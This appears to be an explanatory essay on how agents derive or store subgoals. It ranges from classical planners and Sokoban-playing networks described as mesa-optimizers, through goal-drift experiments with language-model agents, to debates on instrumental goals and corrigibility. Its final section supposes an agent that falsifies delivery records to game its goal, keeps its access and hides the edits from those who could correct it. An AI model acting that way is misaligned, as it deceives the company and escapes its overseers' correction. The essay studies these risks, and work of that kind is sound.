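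The source of the inflexibility is also unclear. *Motivational control of habits* (Eder, Mitschke and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuing debate about whether habits are inherently insensitive to changes in reward, or only seem so because the system that controls them fails to intervene. The same question arises for a delivery agent that passes the airport test only while its planner is monitoring it.

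### Choosing goals by stored value

Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, studied the reverse of Dezfouli and Balleine's arrangement. They proposed that people can select a goal by its stored value and then plan how to reach it. Planning for one goal takes much less computation than using planning to compare many possible goals.

Cushman and Morris used another two-stage game, in which several first moves usually led to the same place but occasionally led elsewhere. Suppose a player chooses a move that usually leads to a blue screen, lands on a green one by accident, and wins there. Winning on green gives a planner no reason to value blue more. A player who stores values only for moves would favour the move just made. But Cushman and Morris found that players became more inclined to choose a *different* move that also usually led to blue. The reward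 had apparently strengthened their original goal of reaching blue.

This is close to stored worth as defined in the airport example. A delivery agent that worked this way and had once earned a bonus on a trip to the airport could set out for the airport again by another road. The experiment shows that flexible planning and stored goal values can work together, so an agent's skill in finding new routes is not evidence that it chose the destination by planning. The experiment does not show how long such values last, or whether people would keep pursuing a goal after learning that it had become worthless.

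Cancelling the order at different times and closing the usual road would bring out some of these differences. The table assumes that the agent knows about the cancellation and that PLANEX already has its plan:

| Agent | Cancelled before departure | Cancelled on the way | Usual road closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| planner whose goals have stated reasons | stays | stops | finds another route |
| planner that launches stored sequences | stays | may finish the sequence | has to plan again |
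| habit strengthened by repetition | may leave | may continue | routine breaks down |
| planner with stored goal values | may leave | may continue | finds another route |
| PLANEX | leaves | continues | asks STRIPS for another route |

PLANEX can behave just like the planner with stored goal values on all three tests, although it keeps no value for the airport. An experimenter could tell them apart only by ending the run and giving both agents a delivery across town. STRIPS would make a new plan without the airport and PLANEX would follow it, but the other agent might still go to the airport.

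## Can a neural network hold methods without values?

Unlike PLANEX's code, a trained neural network consists of numerical weights, and nothing marks some of them as methods and others as values. Mao and colleagues started with goal regression, which needs no stored values, and worked out how large a network must be to carry it out. Their networks are goal-conditioned policies, which take the current state and the goal and output the next action.

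### Achieving preconditions in order

Because goal sets can grow quickly in plain regression, Mao and colleagues use a variant that works on one fact at a time. Its rules have this form:

g ← p₁, p₂, …, pₘ; a

To achieve the fact g, the planner achieves p₁ to pₘ in that order and then carries out action a. Suppose a green block is on a blue block, the blue block is on a red one, and the goal is to clear the red block. The rule is:

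nothing on red ← blue on red, nothing on blue, hand empty; lift blue off red

The agent should clear the blue block before emptying its hand, because lifting the green block would fill the hand again. Once it holds the green block, it can empty its hand in one action by putting the block on the table or back on the blue block. Putting it back on the blue block would undo the previous step, so the planner has to protect "nothing on blue" while it empties the hand. It doesn't have to protect "blue on red", because the shortest ways of clearing the blue block all leave that block where it is.

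Regression width is the largest number of facts the planner has to protect at once. It is 1 for clearing a block and 0 for delivering a package, since no shortest drive involves taking the package out of the truck on the way.

If a problem has N possible facts and a regression width of k, the search takes time O(Nᵏ⁺¹), leaving aside the work of listing actions and orders. Each subproblem consists of one fact to achieve and at most k facts to protect, so there are about Nᵏ⁺¹ subproblems. With 100 facts and a width of 1, there are about 10,000. The planner can save each answer, so it never solves the same subproblem twice. It can generate the rules from the operator descriptions. Mao and colleagues prove that a problem with regression width k has a forward width, the measure that IW search is based on, of at most k + 1.

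The bound holds only if the planner can extend a shortest plan for the first few preconditions into a shortest plan for all of them. Sussman's block problem fails this condition. Sokoban can fail it even with one goal, because several boxes may block the way and no simple rule determines which to move first, so Sokoban has no constant regression width.

### One step of regression per layer

Mao and colleagues study relational neural networks, which include transformers, the architecture behind most language models. These networks represent facts about objects and groups of objects. They use the same weights for every object, so a network trained with ten packages can also run with fifty.

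Each layer, or small group of layers, can carry out one step of regression. Suppose the package is at the post office in city A, its destination is in city B, and the vehicles stand ready. The network would then compute:

| Step | Current subgoal | First precondition that is still false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | package at the address in B | package in truck B |
| 2 | package in truck B | package at airport B |
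| 3 | package at airport B | package in the plane |
| 4 | package in the plane | package at airport A |
| 5 | package at airport A | package in truck A |
| 6 | package in truck A | none, so the output is "load truck A" |

After the agent loads the truck, the network runs again on the new state. If the package is going across town instead, the network reaches "load truck A" in the second step, and on the next run it sends the truck to the address. Its weights are the same in both cases. "Package at airport A" appears only in its activations (the numbers it computes for a particular input), and only if the goal requires it. Such a network would pass the devaluation test.

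This short calculation depends on a rule selector, which looks at the state and picks the right rule at once. In step 3, for example, a truck could also bring a package to airport B from elsewhere in city B. The selector chooses the plane because the package is in another city. Without a selector, the network has to keep track of the alternatives, which makes it much larger:

| Form of regression | Number of layers grows with | Facts the network must consider together |
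|---|---|---|
| plain | length of the plan | the largest goal set |
| one precondition at a time | length of the plan | k + 1 |
| one precondition at a time, with a rule selector | depth of the chain of subgoals | one subgoal and the facts it must protect |

If each rule has two preconditions that need work, a chain ten levels deep is enough for a plan of about a thousand actions. But the construction does not produce the selector, so people have to write it or a program has to learn it, and a simple one may not exist. Mao and colleagues give a simple selector for the blocks world and say that none exists for Sokoban. Problems with limited space or other scarce resources can have the same difficulty, because choosing an object then requires a wider comparison.

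### Training networks of different depths

To test the theory, Mao and colleagues trained networks on problems with at most ten objects, then gave them problems with up to 50. They used policy-gradient training, a form of reinforcement learning that makes actions more likely when reward follows them. Some networks could apply the same layer more times in larger problems, so their depth grew with the number of objects, n.

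| Task and measure | Layers | n = 10 | n = 30 | n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly3, success rate | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0 |
| | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Logistics, success rate | 3 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| | n/5 + 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clearing a block, actions needed | 3 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 15.7 |
| | n/10 + 3 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

In Assembly3, the agent selects an object of type A, then a B that matches it, then a C that matches the B. Before it chooses the A, it has to check that there is a matching B that has a matching C. This check takes two steps of regression, and a single layer can do only one.

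The logistics task has trucks but no planes, and the hard part is finding a route between cities. A three-layer network can't trace a long route back to the truck. In the blocks world, both networks cleared the block every time, because an agent can always succeed by putting blocks on the table at random, but the shallow network moved many blocks unnecessarily.

A network can therefore carry out goal regression without storing values, and training with reward can produce networks whose performance depends on depth as the theory predicts. But these experiments measured only the networks' behavior. A network with enough layers could also find routes by computing every city's distance from the destination, which would be a cost-to-go.

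Training also rewarded the networks for using the goal. The target city or block changed at random, so a fixed value for one city would have lowered the reward. A fixed value for something useful in nearly every problem, such as an empty hand, might have lowered it only slightly. The construction doesn't rule out such a value alongside the methods, and good performance on new problems wouldn't reveal it.

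A network may be able to contain a search procedure that training does not find. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that gradient-based training can produce a transformer that performs depth-first search, if the training examples are suitable and spell out the reasoning steps. A network with k layers can look 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead, which is five steps with five layers and 33 with eight. The paper also cites Brinkmann and colleagues, who in 2024 identified a mechanism for backward chaining, which works much like goal regression, in a transformer trained to find paths through trees. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not provide worked examples, so finding out what it produces requires looking inside the trained networks.

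### Plans inside Sokoban players

Two groups of researchers looked inside networks that had learned Sokoban from reward. The player must push four boxes onto four targets and can't pull the boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Neither network had a built-in planning algorithm or model of the game. Both have a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers, and they update it three times before every move.

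Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the network represents, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. They trained linear probes, which are classifiers that read a property from a weighted sum of activations. The probes predicted these directions much better from the network's memory than from the board.

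Together, the predicted directions form routes from boxes to targets. The network extends these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and replaces any route that turns out to be blocked. The routes became more accurate while Bush and colleagues made the player wait five steps before moving. Probes for the next ten actions in order did only slightly better than probes that saw the board alone. The plan therefore seems to be a map of what to do on each square rather than a list of moves.

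The researchers tested whether the player acts on this map by changing it. They designed levels with a short and a long route, then altered the activations so that the network represented the short route as one it would never use and the first step of the long route as planned. When they altered the last layer, the player walked the long way in 98.8% of levels and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size had the same effect in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels, respectively.

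*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains how a network of the same design builds its routes. The network's memory contains 96 channels, each with one number per square, and 59 of them represent planned paths. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means that the player will push a box right from that square.

Erasing what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. By editing the channels for box and player movements, the researchers could make the player take a different action of their choice in 88.1% of cases.

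The weights between the channels extend a path one square at a time. Working backwards from a target amounts to a simple form of regression, because a box can reach the target only from a neighbouring square, by a push in the right direction. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it so another can replace it. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative numbers positive, the neighbouring part of a long-term path survived in 85.1% of cases. Other weights make competing paths suppress one another until the strongest remains.

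These weights encode how boxes move, and the network applies them to new arrangements of walls and targets. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar structures in four more networks they trained separately. In the main network, the weights for choosing between paths had formed after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

So reinforcement learning can find a planning procedure without worked examples. The board-shaped memory probably helped, and the researchers acknowledge that other kinds of network may learn something different. The procedure has a limited range, rather like the three-layer network in the logistics task. The network solved zigzag levels up to 15 squares wide but failed on wider ones, because the numbers faded along the path. Multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 raised the limit to 25 squares.

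### Value estimates beside the plan

Both Sokoban networks also estimate value. They are actor-critic agents, with one output for choosing actions and another for predicting future reward. During training, this prediction helps determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The trained network does not use the prediction to choose moves, so removing that output would not change how it plays. But both outputs draw on the same memory, and training the prediction also shaped the layers that form the plan.

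Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the value output probably counts the squares on the planned paths. If so, the network computes a cost-to-go from its plan, whereas the values in the delivery agent's table determined its route.

The path channels also resemble values. Targets raise the numbers in them, obstacles lower the numbers, and the network follows the strongest path. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the channels to a Q function, which estimates how good each action is in a given state. But the network computes these numbers from the current board, so a square on the way to a target in one level gets no lasting value and may be irrelevant in the next.

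The numbers do not quite match the reward either. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1, but the path channels do not encode path length. The network usually picks the shorter path only because it connects to the target first. In one test, the researchers inserted two unfinished paths into the network's memory, each two squares short of the target, and it chose the 13-square path over the seven-square one.

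Taufeeque and colleagues therefore call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal by its own internal reasoning, possibly a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The difference is harmless here, but it shows that a network can recompute its subgoals for every level and still have learned a slightly different goal from the one the reward specified.

These experiments can't show whether the network values placing a box for its own sake. The reward included 1 point for each box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, which always required filling every target, so placing a box and finishing the level nearly always went together. Separating the two would require levels in which putting a box on a particular target gets in the way of finishing.

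### Working backwards from a rhyme

In a language model, the goal can change with every prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers broke the model's activations into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line. The "rabbit" feature also activated features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". The planned ending therefore influenced the words leading up to it, much as a goal determines earlier steps in goal regression.

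Suppressing the "rabbit" feature changed those intermediate words to suit "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the same kind of change had an effect only at the line break.

The researchers found features for rhymes, candidate words and comparisons, but no estimate of how good each ending would be. This is weak evidence that the model had no such estimate, because their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small part of what the model was doing. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems.

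Other models plan less in this task. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if there is evidence that its representation of a future word causes it both to produce that word and to prepare for it. They tested Qwen-3 models with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "an" before it reaches "accountant". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters consistently chose "an" where it was needed. Switching off the features for the planned word made the correct article less likely in these cases, and strengthening them helped smaller models that had failed.

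When writing couplets, the Qwen models often picked a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it. Planning increased with size, so today's much larger models may well plan further ahead. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from the activations of Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information, so a probe can find a plan that the model doesn't use.

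### Values that do not decide the action

The same is true of values. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied three language models as agents in a small maze and a simulated online shop. In the maze, they trained probes to read how far from the goal each possible move would leave the agent, given the map it had seen so far. In the shop, they had the model continue 40 times from each product it could click on and used the average result as that product's value.

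The probes could identify the better action from the models' activations even when the models chose a worse one:

| Environment | Probe right, model wrong | Model right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| maze | 34.2–58.3% of decisions | 0.1–1.8% |
| shop | 39.8–43.9% | 8.3–12.7% |

Luo and colleagues then tried to make the models act on these values. Changing the activations along the probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects. It worked better to measure how activations differ when one action is actually better than another, and apply that difference to the model. Combining this method with the probe raised the largest model's average reward in the shop from 0.358 to 0.452.

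All three models are much weaker than the best current ones, which may make better use of such information. The values are also close to a cost-to-go, because they concern a particular maze or shopping request. The researchers did not test whether a value remained after the task changed, so the values are not evidence of stored worth. Even if a value did remain, the models often fail to follow the values they represent, so an experimenter would also have to alter the leftover value and see whether the agent's choices changed.

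## Language-model agents and the dispute over capable trained agents

A current AI agent is a language model with tools that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing the next action. Much of the know-how it uses is ordinary text, such as written procedures it can consult as it works. Anyone can open these procedures and check them for stored values, whereas finding a plan or a value in a network's activations takes a lot of work.

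### Skill files

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a widely used format for these procedures. A skill is a folder containing a text file with a name, a short description and instructions. The agent reads it in stages:

1. At the start of a run, the names and descriptions of all installed skills appear in its prompt.
2. If the model judges that a skill is relevant to the task, it opens the instructions.
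3. The instructions can point to further files, which it opens only if it needs them.

Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF documents. The advice on filling in forms is in a separate file, so an agent with a different PDF task doesn't have to read it. The folder also contains a script that extracts a form's fields, and the agent can run it without reading the code.

A delivery company might write a skill with the description "for packages going to another city" and instructions to truck the package to the airport, fly it to that city and truck it to the address. This is close to an HTN method, with the description in place of the task and preconditions, and the instructions in place of the subtasks. If a package is going across town, the description doesn't fit, so the agent doesn't need to open the instructions. But a language model can interpret the description and instructions more loosely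 than SHOP interprets a method. If there is a new road between the cities, the model may infer that the flight is unnecessary.

### What skills add

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such files help. The benchmark has 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and office work, and a program checks each result. Agents attempted the tasks with and without skills that people had written for that class of problem. The skills could not contain the solution to a particular task. Averaged over 18 combinations of language model and agent software, the pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

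The gain was largest in natural science, where the pass rate rose from 42.0% to 70.8%, and smallest in mathematics and operations research, where it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. Li and colleagues think skills help most where the models' training covered little of the specialised procedure. Some of the gain could also come from the extra text in the prompt, which the study did not control for.

Something like the utility problem appears here too. Agents gained 19.0 points on tasks with two or three skills, but only 10.1 on tasks with four or more. Skills written as comprehensive documentation raised scores by only 0.7 points. On 13 tasks, agents did worse with skills than without because the instructions prescribed an unnecessarily elaborate procedure, displaced a better approach or led them to a program they could not debug. Li and colleagues trace all these failures to skills that give one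 correct procedure without stating when it applies or offering a simpler alternative. A skill that doesn't state when it applies corresponds to an HTN method without preconditions.

Anthropic hopes that agents will eventually write their own skills. In *SkillsBench*, three agents wrote skills before starting each task and scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did without skills. Sometimes they never found the skills again, sometimes writing them took effort away from the task, and some of the skills were confidently wrong. These agents wrote down procedures they had not yet tried, whereas Xu and Muñoz-Avila's learner stored ChatGPT's answer only after a verifier task had confirmed the result.

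None of this shows what the language model itself values. A model whose training gave it a fixed preference for money or access to computers could use a library that contains no values, and the files would look the same. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) distinguish changes in a model's context, the text it is currently processing, from changes in its weights. Starting a new conversation removes changes in context but not changes in weights. Deleting the airport skill removes a written procedure, but if the agent still heads for the airport without a reason, the cause must be elsewhere.

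### Returning from an instrumental goal

Several experiments come close to a devaluation test. They give an agent an instrumental goal, let it pursue that goal for a while, and then check whether it returns to its original goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) introduced this design in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* to look for early signs of intrinsification, in which an AI system permanently adopts an instrumental goal.

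Their agent manages an investment fund. Its top-level goal is to reduce the emissions of the companies in the portfolio, but the prompt instructs it to pursue profit until the fund reaches a certain size. The agent has to notice for itself when this happens. It can then fail by continuing to buy the wrong shares or by not selling those it already has.

Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024. Drift grew with the length of the instrumental phase, and the agents were more likely to keep the wrong shares than to buy more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs, even after instrumental phases of up to 64 steps, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps.

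Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models and swapped the two goals, making profit the top-level goal and low emissions the instrumental one. Their drift score is 0 if all the money is in the right shares and 1 if it is all in the wrong ones. In a harder version, GPT-4o mini carried out the instrumental phase and ten more steps, and a newer model then took over with the whole record in its context. In a third test, the researchers waited 15 steps and then replaced the profit goal in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) with the emissions goal, without telling the agent.

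| Model | After its own 32-step instrumental phase | After taking over from GPT-4o mini | After the edit to the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | low drift | returns fully | follows the new goal |
| GPT-5-mini | low drift | does not reliably return fully | follows the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | low drift | does not reliably return fully | follows the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | clear drift | does not reliably return fully | follows it only with reasoning switched on |
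| Qwen3-235B | clear drift | does not reliably return fully | keeps the old goal |

The newer models consistently recognised when the instrumental phase was over. When they failed after a takeover, they usually put new money into profitable shares but did not sell the low-emission ones. This would be strange if they had come to value low emissions, since they would then have reason to spend the new money on low-emission shares too. In a related takeover test, GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the profit goal only if the prompt stated that the budget included shares it already held.

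Menon and colleagues also used a simulated emergency room, where the agent sorts a queue of patients. All the models recognised the end of a 30-step instrumental phase. After a takeover, only Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning failed to recover fully. The samples were small, with ten runs per experiment for the fund and five for the emergency room. Newer models have since replaced all those tested.

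### Copied patterns and lost goals

Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by changing the agent's context. They first replaced the instrumental phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in nearly all cases, so distance from the original instruction is not enough to explain it. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its actions and replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of meaningless replies. Such replies contain no instrumental goal that the agent could have come to value, so it was probably copying the pattern of its earlier behaviour. The evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant.

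An agent can also lose its goal. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes binding drift, in which the model no longer links a goal to the right object, from commitment drift, in which the goal is missing from later contexts. For example, a delivery agent might still have the order but load the wrong package, or a summary of its earlier work might omit the order. Both mistakes can happen without a stored value for the airport. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that evaluators still have no standard criterion for goal drift, so similar scores in different studies can reflect different failures.

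Even complete drift in these experiments would not be evidence that the weights store a value for the instrumental goal, because that goal came from the prompt and the agent pursued it within a single conversation. A new conversation would remove both the goal and the agent's pursuit of it. Arike and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test goals acquired in training.

The useless key in Arghal and colleagues' grid world is more relevant, because nothing in the prompt made the key worth collecting. Yet 75% of the agent's wrong moves took it closer to the key. In another grid, where one of two equally short routes to the goal passed a useless key, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. The association would be in the weights, but it could be a routine triggered by the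 sight of a key. The study used one fairly small model and did not test whether the agent would overcome an obstacle to get the key.

### A devaluation test for the weights

Schulz and Scheuber outline a more rigorous experiment, though they have not run it. It is meant to separate two explanations of compulsive behaviour, namely habits that are too strong and planning that is too weak. The researchers would:

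1. train two identical copies of an agent by reward alone, one briefly and one at length
2. make one of the rewarded outcomes worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent
3. test the agent without feedback, so that it cannot learn from the test
4. check whether it still knows which action leads to which outcome
5. switch off the internal pathway that links the cue to the action, if they can find it

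If habits are too strong, only the copy with long training should keep pursuing the worthless outcome. It should still predict what its actions lead to, and should stop once the pathway is switched off. If planning is too weak, both copies should keep pursuing the outcome, even with the pathway switched off, and should be worse at predicting what their actions lead to.

A stored subgoal value would probably produce a third pattern. An agent that valued the airport could still go there after the researchers had cut the link between seeing a package and driving off, even if it knew that no package had to go by air. Closing the usual road would help here too.

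Experiments on language models need a further control because the models' training text includes a great deal about habits and goals. Schulz and Scheuber propose a "told copy", which is the model as it was before the training under study, given a description of that training in its context. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, the description alone is enough to produce the behaviour. They audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, and none had used this control.

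### Are instrumental goals safer?

Without such tests, the dispute over capable trained agents rests largely on argument. *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) begins with an agent that wants only to bake a chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, the agent doesn't care if the oven melts. But when it goes to buy cocoa powder, it has to avoid breaking the eggs, because it still needs them for the cake. An instrumental goal therefore comes with an unstated limit, which is not to make the agent's other subgoals much harder.

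The limit rules out more actions if the cake is itself a means to another goal. Suppose a chef cares only about a restaurant's long-term success. Nobody knows what guests will order tomorrow, so the chef should avoid wasting anything a future dish might need. Other chefs use the same kitchen, so the chef should put the eggs back where they will look for them. Wentworth and Lorell find that this behavior resembles corrigibility, which is roughly an AI system's willingness to let people correct it and to keep them informed.

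Most work in a kitchen needs clean plates, counter space and money, so a chef who wants the restaurant to succeed would keep them available for the other staff. Safety researchers usually regard such general-purpose resources as a source of danger, because an agent with almost any goal has a reason to seize them. Wentworth and Lorell instead extend the chef's example to the whole world, arguing that an agent that avoided interfering with widely useful subgoals would mostly stay out of people's way, whatever those people wanted. They therefore ask whether an AI system needs a terminal goal at all.

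The planners in the earlier sections support the first step of this argument. Causal links would keep a partial-order planner from breaking the eggs before baking, but they protect only what the current plan needs. SHOP would use the last eggs for today's order because tomorrow's orders are not on its task list, and UPOM ignores even a robot's other current tasks. The chef needs at least a forecast of future orders and some idea of what the other chefs are doing, although Wentworth and Lorell write that cooperative reasoning of this kind requires no "special sauce".

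The argument is weaker when extended to everyone else. Wentworth and Lorell concede that the chef might happily harm a taxi driver in another city, because the driver has no part in the restaurant's success. Keeping useful resources available would help the driver only if the agent also took the driver's needs into account. If two people need the same plate, an agent without a top-level goal has no basis for choosing between them.

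### Goals that serve only each other

One reader of the essay replied by describing goals as points in a diagram, with arrows from each goal to the goals it serves. A terminal goal has no outgoing arrow. If there are finitely many goals and each has an outgoing arrow, following the arrows eventually leads back to a goal already visited. An agent with only instrumental goals therefore has at least one cycle among them. In a video game, for example, a player may kill monsters to gain experience and want experience to get better at killing monsters.

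Cycles of goals are a problem for agents that drop a goal when its reason is gone, as in Cohen and Levesque's theory. In the game, each goal is the reason for the other, so neither reason disappears while the player has both goals, and together they act like a terminal goal. The reader suspected that people's goals ultimately lead to some basic drive, such as a desire for achievement, even if some also form cycles.

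The chain of goals can also end outside the agent. STRIPS has no goals between runs. Its subgoals serve a goal that a person enters, which serves something the person wants. But something in the agent still has to make it adopt the goals it receives. In STRIPS, a little code does this, but a trained agent would have to learn to do it and might learn it slightly wrong.

### Strategies that harden

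The AI researcher Richard Ngo considers the distinction in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* confused, and compares goals with genes. Some genes, such as those for chlorophyll in plants, rarely change, and later genes evolved to work with them. These old genes are special only because so many others now depend on them, though an observer who called them terminal, as if plants existed to pass them on, would make some correct predictions. Ngo thinks human values develop in a similar way. People begin with a few early values and find strategies for achieving them, and these strategies become entrenched and lead to further strategies. On this view, no goal is terminal by nature, and goals differ in how strongly they influence other goals and how easily they could be replaced.

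Readers raised several objections. One pointed out that many people never come to love their jobs, however long they work for the money. Another suggested testing whether a goal depends on a belief. Someone who eats spinach because it is healthy may stop after learning that it isn't, while someone who likes chocolate doesn't need a belief to keep liking it. This is essentially a devaluation test, and it can distinguish the two cases without settling whether any goal is terminal by nature. It also allows for goals that weaken but don't disappear when the reason for them is gone, which fits Ngo's picture.

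Ngo assumes that an agent can't create a goal without giving it some lasting influence, much as a company can't hire people without affecting its culture. GPS is a counterexample, since it erases all its goals after a run. The assumption could still be true of trained agents, because no programmer writes the step that erases their goals. A reader said of the company comparison that managers usually dismiss employees who no longer help, but that some employees are hard to dismiss and the staff can end up influencing the managers.

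A strategy can also become fixed without becoming a value, as with SHOP's outdated flight method or a habit strengthened by repetition. Such strategies waste effort, but only an agent that had come to value being at the airport for its own sake would use all its planning ability to get there, and more capable agents would be better at it.

### What training favours

Acting on a stored subgoal value can be cheaper than planning. Suppose it costs 10 cents in computing time to work out whether a package has to fly, and a wasted trip to the airport costs 30 euros. An agent that always goes to the airport saves money if fewer than one order in 300 is for an address across town. If reasoning becomes ten times cheaper, the limit falls to one in 3,000. Stored values are therefore favoured when an agent must act quickly, while working out subgoals afresh is favoured when reasoning is cheap or goals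 change.

This comparison leaves out stored methods. To use a stored method for deliveries to other cities, an agent only has to check the destination, which takes far less time than making a new plan. The need for speed is therefore a reason to store know-how, but it favours storing subgoal values over methods only where the conditions for using a method are hard to state or check.

Long tasks make stored values more useful during training. A reward that comes only after thousands of steps gives little information about which steps helped. A value function passes credit back from later steps to earlier ones, and designers may also reward intermediate steps directly. But values that help in training do not have to guide the finished agent, as the two Sokoban networks showed.

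Noisy rewards make it harder to correct a subgoal's stored value. Suppose a needless trip to the airport lowers the reward by 1, while other causes make the reward vary with a standard deviation of 10. After 100 deliveries across town, the standard error of the average reward is still 1, as large as the reduction caused by the detour. If only one order in a hundred is for an address across town, it takes about 10,000 orders to collect those 100 deliveries.

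A language model receives a new goal with almost every prompt, so training should remove any fixed value it places on being at an airport. But money, access to computers and freedom from interruption are useful in nearly every task, like an empty hand in the blocks world, so a fixed value for them would rarely lower the reward. Training could include tasks in which extra money or access makes the result worse, so that always pursuing them would lower the agent's reward.

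Menon and colleagues' results on reasoning are mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the edited system prompt only when it could reason first, which fits the idea that reasoning helps an agent work out its actions from the current goal. But reasoning did not prevent it from drifting after the instrumental phase, so a model can evidently recognise the right goal and still fail to act on it consistently.

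### Serving the wrong goal

Deriving subgoals afresh doesn't help if the top-level goal is wrong. If someone enters the wrong delivery address, goal regression produces a valid plan for delivering the package to that address.

Training could cause a more serious mistake of the same kind. Suppose it leaves an agent with the goal of maximizing the number of deliveries marked complete in the company's records. Without storing a value for any subgoal, the agent can still work out that editing the records is quicker than driving, that it needs to keep access to them, and that it should hide the edits from anyone who might correct them.

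All these subgoals would pass a devaluation test, because the agent would drop each of them as soon as it stopped helping. Until then, hiding the edits does as much harm as it would if the agent valued secrecy for its own sake. Cohen and Levesque's robot can drop its errand only because the owner's wish is the reason for its goal. But an agent whose goal is to have deliveries marked as complete can keep editing the records even if the company cancels every order.
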